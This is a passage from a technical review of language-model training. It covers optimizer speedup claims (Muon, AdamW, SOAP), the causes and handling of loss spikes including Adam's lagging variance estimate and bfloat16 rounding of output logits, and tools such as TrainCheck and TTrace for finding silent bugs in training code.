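| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Khona and colleagues describe Muon as consistently matching or beating AdamW, but the larger model scored more than three points lower on mathematics when trained with Muon than with AdamW. Muon's training loss was lower in both cases, and it worked better with very large batches. The results are evidence against the idea that Muon's advantage disappears at scale, but they don't include a speedup to compare with 1.1 or 1.4.

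They also didn't tune each optimizer separately. They used the same weight decay throughout and scaled Muon's updates to the same average size as AdamW's, so that one learning rate could serve both. This saves much compute but assumes that the best step size is the same for both optimizers. Qiu and colleagues call matching update sizes in this way incorrect for scaling Muon's learning rate with width. If the shared values suited AdamW better, Muon's advantage could be larger than measured.

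SOAP nearly failed the same comparison because of an implementation default. The standard code updates SOAP's directions only every ten steps or so and leaves out the current gradient. On a 621M model, this caused loss spikes that died down, but an 8B model diverged and ended up much worse than with AdamW. Updating the directions at every step, with the current gradient included, removed the problem, which would have looked like evidence that SOAP doesn't scale if it hadn't been diagnosed.

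Wen, Dang and colleagues also report an 8B run, in which Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. The run used 159 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter, which is close to the case where the earlier benchmark had predicted that ordinary Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. But they chose the settings for both optimizers by hand, so unequal tuning could account for some of the difference.

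Developers have adopted Muon on less evidence than this. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, which shows that Muon can train a very large model but not how AdamW would have done. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports choosing Muon for a family of Portuguese language models after a trial on 25 billion tokens in which its gradient norm was steadier. One of the two measures of steadiness was the typical change in the gradient norm between steps, which was 0.077 for Muon and 0.191 for AdamW. That number also falls if the norm itself is smaller, and Wen and colleagues found that gradient norms differ between optimizers. A steadier norm may be useful in a long training run, but it isn't evidence of a lower final loss.

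### What to ask of a claimed speedup

A reader should first check how the researchers tuned AdamW. They should report the range of learning rates they tried, show that rates above and below the chosen one gave worse results, and give each optimizer the same number of trials. Even an equal number of trials can favour one optimizer if that number is small. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on very small models. A configuration picked at random was on average 7.5% worse than the best one for AdamW and 13.7% worse for Muon. With ten random picks, the best of the ten was within 1% of the overall best for both optimizers. These figures depend on which configurations were in the pool, but they suggest that Muon needs more tuning.

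The comparison should use final losses from complete runs, with a batch size close to the one the reader intends to use. It should cover several model sizes and report how each setting changed with model size. At the largest size, a few extra runs with the learning rate and weight decay doubled and halved would show whether the rule for scaling them still held for both optimizers.

Claims about optimizer speedups should also include training time. Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the same data in every paired test. But on language models, AdamW was ahead after equal time, because Muon processed data at less than half the speed. Their batches had only 4,096 tokens, so the optimizer's own calculations took up a large part of each step, and their code was unoptimized. Wen and colleagues put the extra time for matrix-based optimizers at under 10% with large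 batches and good code, but that can still cancel most of a 1.1x speedup.

Detecting a speedup as small as 1.1 times also requires repeated runs. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, that speedup lowers a loss of 3 by about 0.014, which is slightly less than the 0.015 difference between Zhao and colleagues' two baseline runs on different hardware.

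## Preventing and explaining loss spikes in long training runs

Optimizer comparisons often last days, but the training run that follows can last months, and settings that looked safe in a trial may fail only after hundreds of thousands of steps. The usual sign is a *loss spike*, a sudden rise in training loss. Most spikes subside within a few steps, but some end in *divergence*, in which the loss keeps rising or becomes invalid and doesn't recover. Engineers found ways to prevent or survive many spikes long before anyone could explain them.

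### What operators do when the loss jumps

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. When the loss jumps and stays high, the operator can *roll back*, or resume training from an earlier checkpoint. The operator may also skip the data that came just before the spike, or lower the learning rate. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, list these measures as ones used in training Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT and the Falcon models, and object that such measures treat the symptoms rather than the cause.

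Teams now handle loss spikes largely automatically. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes its approach in *K2-V2* (2025), on a 70-billion-parameter language model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), on six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Its monitor restarts the run only if the lowest loss over a window of recent steps is above one threshold and the highest is above another. The first condition filters out narrow spikes that correct themselves, and the second a loss that is slightly high but steady. In the 70B run, the team rolled back only for wide spikes, which it had sometimes seen hurt the model's task performance.

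For the 375B model, the monitor looked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. The normal loss at the time was about 0.9. The program saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so restarting from the newest one lost little progress. But the thresholds are tuned constants too. When the K2 Team changed the data partway through, the average loss rose to 1.10 and ended at 0.98, so ordinary training would have met the first condition nearly all the time. They warn that the thresholds need retuning whenever the range of the loss shifts.

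Lowering the learning rate also has a limit. Late in the 70B run, the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 0.0000015. The K2 Team suspected that the updates had become too small for the numerical precision and held the rate at that value for the rest of pre-training.

### When spikes occur and how much warning they give

To count spikes, the K2 Team scored the loss $y_t$ at each step against its recent past:

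$$S_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run, and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed. A spike begins when $S_t$ exceeds 5. In one example, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, giving a score of about 15, so a rise of 0.06 would have been enough to count as a spike. This criterion is far more sensitive than the one that triggers a restart.

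The table gives the counts for *K2-Horizon*. Kept spikes occurred on the chain of checkpoints that led to the released model, and discarded ones occurred on stretches of training that the team later abandoned.

| Run | Kept spikes | Discarded spikes | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
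| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The final loss curve for the first phase of the 375B model's training leaves out more than two thirds of the spikes that occurred. The largest rollback in that phase discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

In the earlier 70B run, the learning rate fell steadily and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Five of the six newer models kept their learning rate at its peak throughout pre-training, and their spikes continued to the end. The K2 Team suggest that the constant rate is the reason. The sixth, the 0.9B model, fits this explanation because its rate fell and most of its spikes came early. But it also had a smaller vocabulary, smaller batches and a much shorter run, so the comparison is weak evidence.

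The gradient norm gave little useful warning of loss spikes in the 375B model. The K2 Team estimated the chance that a spike starts at a given step, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. The odds nearly doubled when the norm over the last ten steps was one standard deviation higher than usual (on a logarithmic scale), but the norm from 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The K2 Team point out that a rise so close to the spike may already be part of it. Spikes are also rare enough that one remains unlikely at any given step even after such a rise. On the kept path of phase 1, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps, so nearly doubling the odds raises the chance to only about 1 in 1,300.

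A model can also have problems that don't show up in the loss. In a later training stage, the 3.7B model's scores on the MMLU-Pro and GSM8K benchmarks dropped by about 28 and 15 points at one checkpoint without any loss spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint.

### Whether particular batches cause spikes

Operators skip data because each spike follows a particular batch, and one stretch of the 375B run seems to support this practice. The loss rose to about 18, roughly twenty times its normal level, around step 199,555, so training restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of the repeated attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps.

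The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without trouble. If the data came in the same order, as seems likely, the batches alone were not the cause, since the run got through them with slightly different weights. But new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue.

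Chen and colleagues recount that the PaLM team had similarly found that a spike did not recur when they started from a different checkpoint and replayed the batches that had preceded it. In the K2-Horizon family, the 3.7B and 36B models saw identical batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, but the smaller model had 225 kept spikes and the larger one had 30.

Chen and colleagues examined the role of data more closely by training a 162-million-parameter model at a very high learning rate to provoke spikes. At the peak of one spike, the model should have followed "Command" with "ery", but it gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782, and its loss on "ery" was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7, even though "ery" makes no sense after a comma. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses during training removed the visible spikes but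 produced a worse model.

They also tried automating the operators' remedy with a program that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes soon came back, so a batch can set off a spike only if the network is already vulnerable.

The fast spikes occurred in networks whose normalisation layers had no learned scale. With a learned scale, all five matched runs trained smoothly. This result doesn't explain the K2 Team's spikes, and a slower kind of failure still occurred with the learned scale.

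### Adam's outdated estimate of gradient size

The optimizer may cause some loss spikes. Adam divides each weight's step by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that spikes occur when $v$ lags behind the squared gradient.

The paper's simplest example has a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, so the gradient is $\theta$ and the curvature is always 1. Adam's effective learning rate is $\eta/\sqrt v$. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the gradients and $v$ shrink, so the effective rate rises. At this curvature, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at a learning rate of 2. Momentum raises that limit by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 19 for $\beta_1 = 0.9$, to 38. In the experiments, the effective rate always reached about 38 just before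 the loss spiked, whatever the nominal learning rate.

Overshooting then makes the gradient grow, which ought to raise $v$ and shorten the steps. But while the new gradients are still small compared with the remembered ones,

$$v_t \approx \beta_2\, v_{t-1}$$

and $v$ keeps falling. In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the effective rate crossed the limit at step 782, and $v$ did not start to rise until step 845. By then the loss had spiked. The large gradients finally pushed $v$ up, the steps became shorter and the loss recovered. When Bai and colleagues lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.5 and $\beta_1$ to 0.6, $v$ followed the gradient closely and the loss merely oscillated.

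A real network has many weights, and the limit of $2/\eta$ applies to its steepest curvature after Adam's rescaling. Crossing that limit isn't enough to raise the loss, because the gradient may point in a gentler direction. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the gradient:

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\|g\|^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\hat H$ is the rescaled matrix of curvatures. In a 10-million-parameter transformer trained on synthetic reasoning problems, $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ stayed above $2/\eta$ for three steps in a row at each of seven spikes and at no other time. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the test can't quite forecast spikes, because at each step it also uses the value from the following step. Before each spike, $v$ for the embeddings and some attention weights shrank by a factor of about 0.999 per step, almost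 exactly $\beta_2$.

The researchers also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and less often with lower values. This is the closest the evidence comes to a production run. The researchers say that measuring curvature in models far above 200 million parameters still takes a lot of compute. They acknowledge that the shape of the loss landscape probably contributes to spikes in large models as well.

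Many large runs already use a shorter memory, with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The K2 Team and Chen and colleagues both used this setting and still had spikes, so a long memory can't be the only cause. Porian and colleagues also found that lowering $\beta_2$ has a drawback when batches are small.

The lagging average might explain why the K2 Team saw so little warning in the gradient norm. Bai and colleagues saw gradients shrink in certain layers before a spike, which could easily go unnoticed in a single norm for the whole network. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation at the scale of the K2 runs.

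### Attention logits and QK-Norm

Spikes can also start in the attention layers. For each pair of words, the network computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$ with $d$ entries each, and the attention logit is

$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt d}$$

The network learns the weights that produce the query $q$ and the key $k$, whose dot product gives the attention logit. If both vectors double in length, the logit quadruples. Large logits make softmax put nearly all its weight on one word. A word's share $p$ of the attention changes with its logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is then close to zero, so training can hardly correct a poor choice. Yet a small relative change in the weights can shift a large logit enough to switch attention abruptly to another word.

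QK-Norm limits the size of attention logits by normalising $q$ and $k$ before multiplying them. If the entries of each vector have a root mean square of 1, both vectors have length $\sqrt d$ and the logit $q \cdot k / \sqrt d$ can't exceed $\sqrt d$. Without a learned scale, the limit for vectors with 128 entries is 11.3, no matter how large the weights grow.

Zhou and colleagues found that attention logits grow with network width when they are calculated without QK-Norm. Chen and colleagues cite Wortsman and colleagues (2024) as recommending QK-Norm to counter this growth. Wortsman and colleagues had reproduced large-model instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate. QK-Norm also slightly raised benchmark scores in the comparison of transformer changes. But it can't stop every kind of failure, since many of Chen and colleagues' runs diverged even though all of the runs used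 it.

### Output logits and z-loss

The last layer of a language model multiplies its final activations $h$ by a matrix $E$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of output logits, $z = Eh$, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. The PaLM team noticed that growth in these logits accompanied instability and added a penalty called *z-loss*:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

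$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.0001. For two options with logits of 1 and 2, $\log Z$ is about 2.3 and the penalty is 0.0005, too small to matter. If both logits rise by 300, the ordinary loss stays the same, but $\log Z$ becomes 302.3 and the penalty becomes 9.1, far larger than a trained model's normal loss.

z-loss became a common safeguard. According to Chen and colleagues, the open-source Marin project uses it in its latest recipe together with Hyperball, and results in its trials got substantially worse without it. Google's Gemma 2 instead passes its output logits through a function that limits their size.

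None of this explains why large output logits are dangerous. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 300 to every logit shouldn't affect training. Chen and colleagues investigated why it does.

### Why Adam makes the output logits drift

The gradient for the output matrix is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial E} = (p - y)\,h^\top$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Both lists add up to one, so the entries of $p - y$ add up to zero. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first being correct, they are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Plain SGD moves the three rows of $E$ in proportion to these numbers and with the opposite sign. The changes cancel, and the average row, or mean output embedding, stays where it was.

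Adam breaks the balance because it rescales each entry separately. Its first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so one row moves up, two move down by the same amount, and the mean moves down. Later steps are less extreme, but each entry still has its own $v$, which depends strongly on how often the token occurs, so the changes still don't cancel. The mean embedding drifts, and all the output logits shift with it. Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk (2025) traced the drift to this cause before Chen and colleagues studied it.

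In exact arithmetic, the shift does nothing. If every logit rises by $c$, softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same vector $\mu$ to every row of $E$ leaves the probabilities and the gradient for $E$ unchanged. The gradient that passes back to the rest of the network, $E^\top(p - y)$, changes by $\mu$ times the sum of the entries of $p - y$, which is zero. Without weight decay, a network with a large drift should therefore train exactly like one without any.

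### How rounding makes the drift harmful

Floating-point arithmetic is inexact. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-7}$ apart. The spacing is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, but it is 2 between 256 and 512.

Logits of 1 and 2 give the second option a probability of 0.73. Adding 300 to both should leave it at 0.73, but bfloat16 can't represent 301 and rounds it to 300. The logits become 300 and 302, and the probability rises to 0.88. If the shift is 300.5 instead, both values round to 302 and the probability becomes 0.5. Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit first to avoid overflow, but this doesn't help here because rounding has already changed the difference between the logits.

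Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by changing only the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount given by Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. FP32, the most precise setting, used 32-bit numbers for the whole layer. BF16 mixed, the usual setting, kept the weights in 32 bits but rounded them to bfloat16 for each multiplication. BF16 true also stored the layer's weights and optimizer averages in bfloat16.

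The table shows how many of five runs failed at each peak learning rate. A dash means that there is no reported result.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 true | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A run counted as failed if, in the second half of training, its loss on held-out text was at least 0.01 above its earlier best at three evaluations in a row. A small increase was enough to meet this criterion, but at the highest learning rate the loss diverged. The failures, which Chen and colleagues call "time-bomb spikes", came late in runs that had looked healthy until then.

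They also recomputed the logits in FP32 at regular intervals and compared them with the bfloat16 ones. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but none of those runs failed. Large logits were therefore harmful only when combined with coarse rounding, at least over 16 billion tokens.

The same kind of late failure appeared in 404-million-parameter models trained on 96 billion tokens. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the loss in the run with the higher rate began to climb and never recovered. In the 28-million-parameter models, shorter runs ended before the damage became severe. A recipe can therefore look stable in a short trial but fail in a longer run.

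Production runs differ from these conditions. The K2-Horizon models had peak learning rates of 0.00014 to 0.0008, whereas the 28M models failed in BF16 mixed precision only at 0.03 or above, although small models generally tolerate higher rates. Chen and colleagues also turned off weight decay, which delays the failures, and used small batches, which seemed to make them happen sooner. They acknowledge that the findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. Their largest models had 1.4 billion parameters, and they ran the precision tests only on the smallest size.

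### Replacing Adam in the output layer

Running the output layer in FP32 is the most direct remedy, but it slows training because the layer is one of the largest multiplications in the model and hardware does 32-bit arithmetic much more slowly. The logits also take up twice the memory.

Chen and colleagues propose training the output layer using SGD with momentum and keeping AdamW for everything else. SGD treats every row alike, so the changes still cancel and the mean doesn't move. It also stores one fewer running average than AdamW. But the momentum coefficient has to be high, because SGD lacks Adam's relatively large steps for rare tokens. Raising the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the eventual step length by ten and gave a better result in nearly every test. The Stollenwerks had tried the same optimizer with 0.9 and found it slightly worse than their own method, possibly because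 the coefficient was too low.

In the long 404M runs, SGD with momentum was stable at every learning rate. AdamW improved considerably with a coefficient of 0.99 for the output layer, but every version, including those with z-loss, failed at the highest learning rate.

The main advantage of SGD with momentum over z-loss is that it tolerates higher learning rates. In a separate test on fast spikes, with learning rates from 0.1 to 0.3, the lowest loss at 404M was 3.161 for z-loss and 3.167 for SGD with momentum. z-loss did best at 0.1 and diverged at 0.25, while SGD improved slightly as the rate rose. An engineer who already has a well-chosen learning rate would therefore reduce the loss little, if at all, by switching to SGD. With the output layer in BF16 true, SGD ended with a noticeably higher loss than z-loss, apparently because it learned more slowly.

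### What counts as a diagnosis

z-loss had kept runs stable for years before this explanation appeared. Engineers knew that output logits grew before some failures and that a penalty on their size helped, which was enough to prevent the problem. It was not enough to predict that the same recipe would become riskier in a longer run or at lower precision, or that a more precise output layer could do the work of the penalty. An explanation that makes such predictions can fail a test, and this one passed when Chen and colleagues changed the precision.

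Their other main argument is weaker. Chen and colleagues found that z-loss, SGD with momentum and $\mu$-centering (subtracting the average row from $E$ after every step) all kept the rounding error small and prevented late failures in the 28M models, which they take as a sign of a shared mechanism. But anything that keeps logits small will also keep their rounding error small, whether or not that error causes the failures.

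In exact arithmetic without weight decay, $\mu$-centering changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, so it should not affect whether a run diverges. In bfloat16, however, it prevented divergence in all five runs, which is hard to explain unless rounding is involved.

It is less clear which rounding errors cause the failures, because FP32 made both the logits and the gradients of the output layer more precise. BF16 true also stores the weights at low precision, so small updates can be lost, which may partly explain its earlier failures. Chen and colleagues tried a corrected loss function by Barron and colleagues (2026), which fixes a rounding error in the gradient but doesn't restore differences between logits that bfloat16 has already lost. In BF16 mixed at the highest learning rate, all five ordinary runs had failed, but none of the corrected runs did, even though their logit errors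 kept growing. In BF16 true, the correction only delayed the failures. So growing logit errors were not enough to cause divergence in the standard setting, at least within the length of these runs, and gradient errors probably matter too.

A direct test would add the same large vector to every row of $E$ in a healthy run, which in exact arithmetic would not change the model's predictions. If the loss rose at once in bfloat16 but not in FP32, rounding of the logits would be enough to raise it. If the run failed only after further training, the researchers could correct only the gradient and see whether the run survived.

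The first task after a spike in a production run is to identify the mechanism that caused it. A checkpoint that fails five times out of six, like the one at step 199,500 of the 375B run, is a good place to look. Engineers could replay those 40 steps while recording the attention logits, the gap between bfloat16 and FP32 output logits, and each layer's $v$ and current squared gradient. The K2 Team got past that point by rolling back further and reported no cause.

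## Finding silent errors in training code

A *silent error* makes the computation or the model wrong without stopping the run or raising an error message, so it is harder to notice than a loss spike. Mismatched BatchNorm statistics are one example. Large runs create many more opportunities for such errors because the software has to split one model across hundreds of processors and keep the parts consistent.

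### Why the loss still falls when the program is wrong

Suppose a bug makes the program compute a gradient $\tilde g$ instead of the true gradient $g$. With plain SGD, one small step then changes the loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal L \approx -\eta\; g \cdot \tilde g$$

The loss falls whenever the dot product $g \cdot \tilde g$ of the true gradient $g$ and the computed gradient $\tilde g$ is positive, so $\tilde g$ only has to point roughly the right way. If all the entries of the gradient had the same size and a bug reversed the sign of a tenth of them, the loss would still fall at 80% of the normal rate on that step.

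Other bugs supply the wrong data to calculations that are otherwise correct. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an error in the input software for the Pixtral model. When given a batch of several items, the software returned only the first, so the model trained on a fraction of its data. The loss can still fall when this happens.

A poor result from a faulty program also looks much like one from bad settings, which are always a plausible explanation when most of the recipe came from trial and error. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, adds each new gradient to the old one unless the program clears the old one first. If a programmer forgets to do this, every step uses the sum of all gradients so far, and training becomes unstable, as it does when the learning rate is too high. Lowering the learning rate may even bring some improvement, which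 seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues found that developers often change settings and rerun the job while the cause lies elsewhere.

Comparing a program's loss curve with that of a correct program is a slow and not very sensitive way to find silent errors. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a bug that selected the wrong word embeddings when the model was split across processors. The model's loss took more than 4,000 steps, or over six hours, to differ from the correct run's by 3%.

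### The LayerNorm copies in BLOOM-176B

The BigScience project trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months. The team had previously spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model in float16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, and its loss kept diverging. For BLOOM they switched to bfloat16 and a new component, BF16Optimizer, which Olatunji Ruwase had developed that January. Training went far more smoothly, but the new optimizer contained a bug.

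BigScience reports that one copy of the model needs 48 GPUs, so the 384 GPUs held eight copies, each working on different data. Within a copy, *tensor parallelism* splits the large weight matrices among several GPUs. LayerNorm, a kind of normalisation layer, has too few weights to be worth splitting, so each GPU in the group keeps all of them. These duplicates start out identical but stay that way only if they receive identical updates.

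The bug was in *gradient clipping*, a safeguard that shrinks the gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

BF16Optimizer clipped the gradient of the duplicated layers only on the first GPU. With a threshold of 1 and a gradient norm of 4, the first GPU would scale the gradient to a quarter of its size, while the others would leave it unchanged. Adam's division by $\sqrt v$ would cancel a constant difference in scale, but the clipping factor changes from step to step, so the duplicates drifted apart.

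The drift did little visible harm during training because each GPU's slice of the next layer took its input from the local LayerNorm and could adapt to it. But when engineers merged the pieces into one checkpoint, they could keep only one version of each LayerNorm. Most slices then received inputs from a LayerNorm whose weights they had not trained with. A similar mismatch occurs when a BatchNorm network switches to stored averages.

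Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the error in a small language model. Merging the weights raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000, so the hidden damage was growing.

The BLOOM developers found the error after 10 days, while investigating a different problem. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues are inconsistent about what followed. In one passage they report that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more days, and in another that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days.

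### Checking rules that healthy runs obey

To see how typical this case was, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors from bug reports, programming forums and two industrial accounts. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, compilers 8% and other factors 4%. The researchers kept only well-documented errors with known causes, so errors that nobody noticed or explained are missing, and the real mix could be different.

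The tool TrainCheck looks for violated *invariants*, which are rules that should hold throughout a healthy run. It first records function calls and weight changes in small example programs that are known to work. It then fills in general templates, such as "these two values should be equal" or "this function call should contain that event", and keeps the rules that fit the recordings. It tests those rules continuously during a real training run.

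Many rules hold only under certain conditions, which TrainCheck must also infer. The rule that exposes BLOOM's error is that if tensor parallelism does not split a weight, every GPU in the group must hold the same value for it. Without that condition, only one pair of weights in the recordings matched for every 38 that did not, so a method that kept only common patterns would have discarded the rule. TrainCheck instead searches for a property that separates the matching pairs from the others, and discards the rule only if it can't find one.

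TrainCheck inferred this rule from a run on two GPUs. In the reproduction, clipping first took effect at the second step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch at the third. It compares fingerprints of the weights, so a difference of 0.00000001 in one value is enough to trigger a report. The violations appeared only within a tensor-parallel group, not between copies of the model working on different data, so comparing BLOOM's eight copies with each other would probably not have revealed the error.

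Jiang, Zhou and colleagues then reproduced 20 real errors, six from their earlier collection and 14 new ones. TrainCheck caught 18, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close to it in the other eight. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught two, both in models that had stopped learning completely. TrainCheck also helped to find six previously unknown bugs in training libraries.

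TrainCheck missed two errors. One made training stop early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps. TrainCheck didn't catch it because each step was correct and the tool doesn't track ordinary numbers such as a step count. The other error was in the code that saves checkpoints.

The 18 detections also depended on suitable examples. With five example programs drawn at random from general tutorials, TrainCheck caught on average only 76% of the errors it had caught before. One missed bug involved mixture-of-experts layers, which appeared in only one of the 15 available tutorials for that library. Few working programs use new components yet, so these are the hardest to check.

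In 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2% when it learned its rules from five or six programs of the same type, and below 5% with two or three. If the rate is the share of rules that fail wrongly, a set of 100 rules at 2% would still raise up to two false alarms in a run without bugs. In one investigation, with rules learned from a single unrelated program, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Most of the others were easy to dismiss, such as warnings that the program never called a function its model didn't use.

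Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%. In two toy programs, steps took 1.4 and 1.6 times as long because they are normally so short. These measurements come from small servers with one or eight GPUs, and the slowdown on hundreds of GPUs is unknown.

### Comparing every layer with a trusted program

TrainCheck can require BLOOM's LayerNorm copies to be exactly equal because they should all go through the same arithmetic. Most values in a model split across GPUs have no duplicate, so TTrace compares them with values from a simpler program that runs the same model on one GPU and is less likely to contain mistakes. Both programs start from the same weights and process the same data for one step. TTrace then reassembles the pieces of the split model and compares activations, gradients and updated weights layer by layer.

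The two programs will never agree exactly, because splitting a sum across GPUs changes its rounding. TTrace measures the relative difference between a reference value $A$ and the corresponding value $B$ in the split model:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\|A - B\|}{\|A\|}$$

TTrace sets a separate limit for each value because rounding errors build up from layer to layer at different rates in different parts of the network. To find these limits, it runs the trusted program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of one rounding error. The difference between the two runs at each layer shows how much an error of that size normally grows. If the split model differs from the trusted program by much more than that, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

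Jiang, Fu and colleagues support this procedure with a proof that the expected error in a layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers if no layer greatly amplifies small changes. Transformer layers meet this condition with high probability at initialisation. In tests with up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed near the precision limit of bfloat16, while the errors from two bugs reached about 100 times that limit, so the exact threshold hardly matters for these two bugs. Unlike the TrainCheck study, this work did not measure a false-alarm rate over many healthy programs.

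A fault in an early layer distorts the output of every later layer, which makes the source hard to find. TTrace therefore has a second mode that replaces the input of every layer with the same generated values in both programs. This stops errors from spreading, so only the faulty layer's output differs between the two.

TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two widely used training packages from NVIDIA. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. In one of these, the program failed to synchronise LayerNorm weights across GPUs. This closely resembles BLOOM's error, which occurred in a different framework three years earlier. Detecting the wrong-embedding bug took 54 seconds with TTrace, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes using loss curves.

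A one-step test on fresh weights can miss faults that appear later, as BLOOM's fault did in the reproduction. The trusted program must also fit on one GPU, which usually means testing a smaller version of the model. The comparison will also miss any bug present in both programs.

Teams also compare a program with its own earlier version. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes a training codebase built on an outside project. The laboratory merged changes from that project 46 times in seven weeks. After each update, engineers run 50 steps with all randomness fixed, and the loss, gradient norm and peak memory must match the old version bit for bit. If they don't, the engineers search the changes for the cause. The test needs no tolerance for rounding differences, but it can't detect a bug that was already in the old version.

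### Learning to recognise faults from training curves

Another approach is to train a classifier on recordings of healthy and faulty runs, in the hope that it will recognise the same faults in other runs. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) provides recordings for this purpose from 14,227 training runs of 59 small programs adapted from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Of the runs, 9,845 contain a deliberately inserted fault from one of seven categories, such as a bad learning rate, a wrong loss function or a swapped optimizer. Each recording contains 30 values for every pass through the data, including losses, gradient sizes and activation statistics.

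The released baselines perform poorly on programs that were not in the training set. Balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes, was at most 0.60 for telling faulty runs from healthy ones, where guessing gives 0.50. It reached 0.465 for identifying which of the seven fault types was present, where guessing gives 0.14. Faults in the weights' initial values were the easiest to recognise, while the classifier almost never correctly identified a changed optimizer or activation function.

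The selection of faults makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Jahan trained each altered program 15 times and kept it only if its accuracy differed clearly from the original's. This removes harmless changes, but it also removes faults whose effect is too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds, and engineers need the most help with those faults.

*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) examines how much of a classifier's success comes from having seen other runs of the same program. It uses a different collection, DynFault, with 5,542 recordings from 38 programs. When runs of the same program could appear in both training and test data, a simple classifier distinguished four fault types with a balanced accuracy of 0.469. On unseen programs, its accuracy fell to 0.279, with a confidence interval that included the 0.25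 expected from guessing. The accuracy of two published methods that use more flexible classifiers fell further, from above 0.65 to 0.32.

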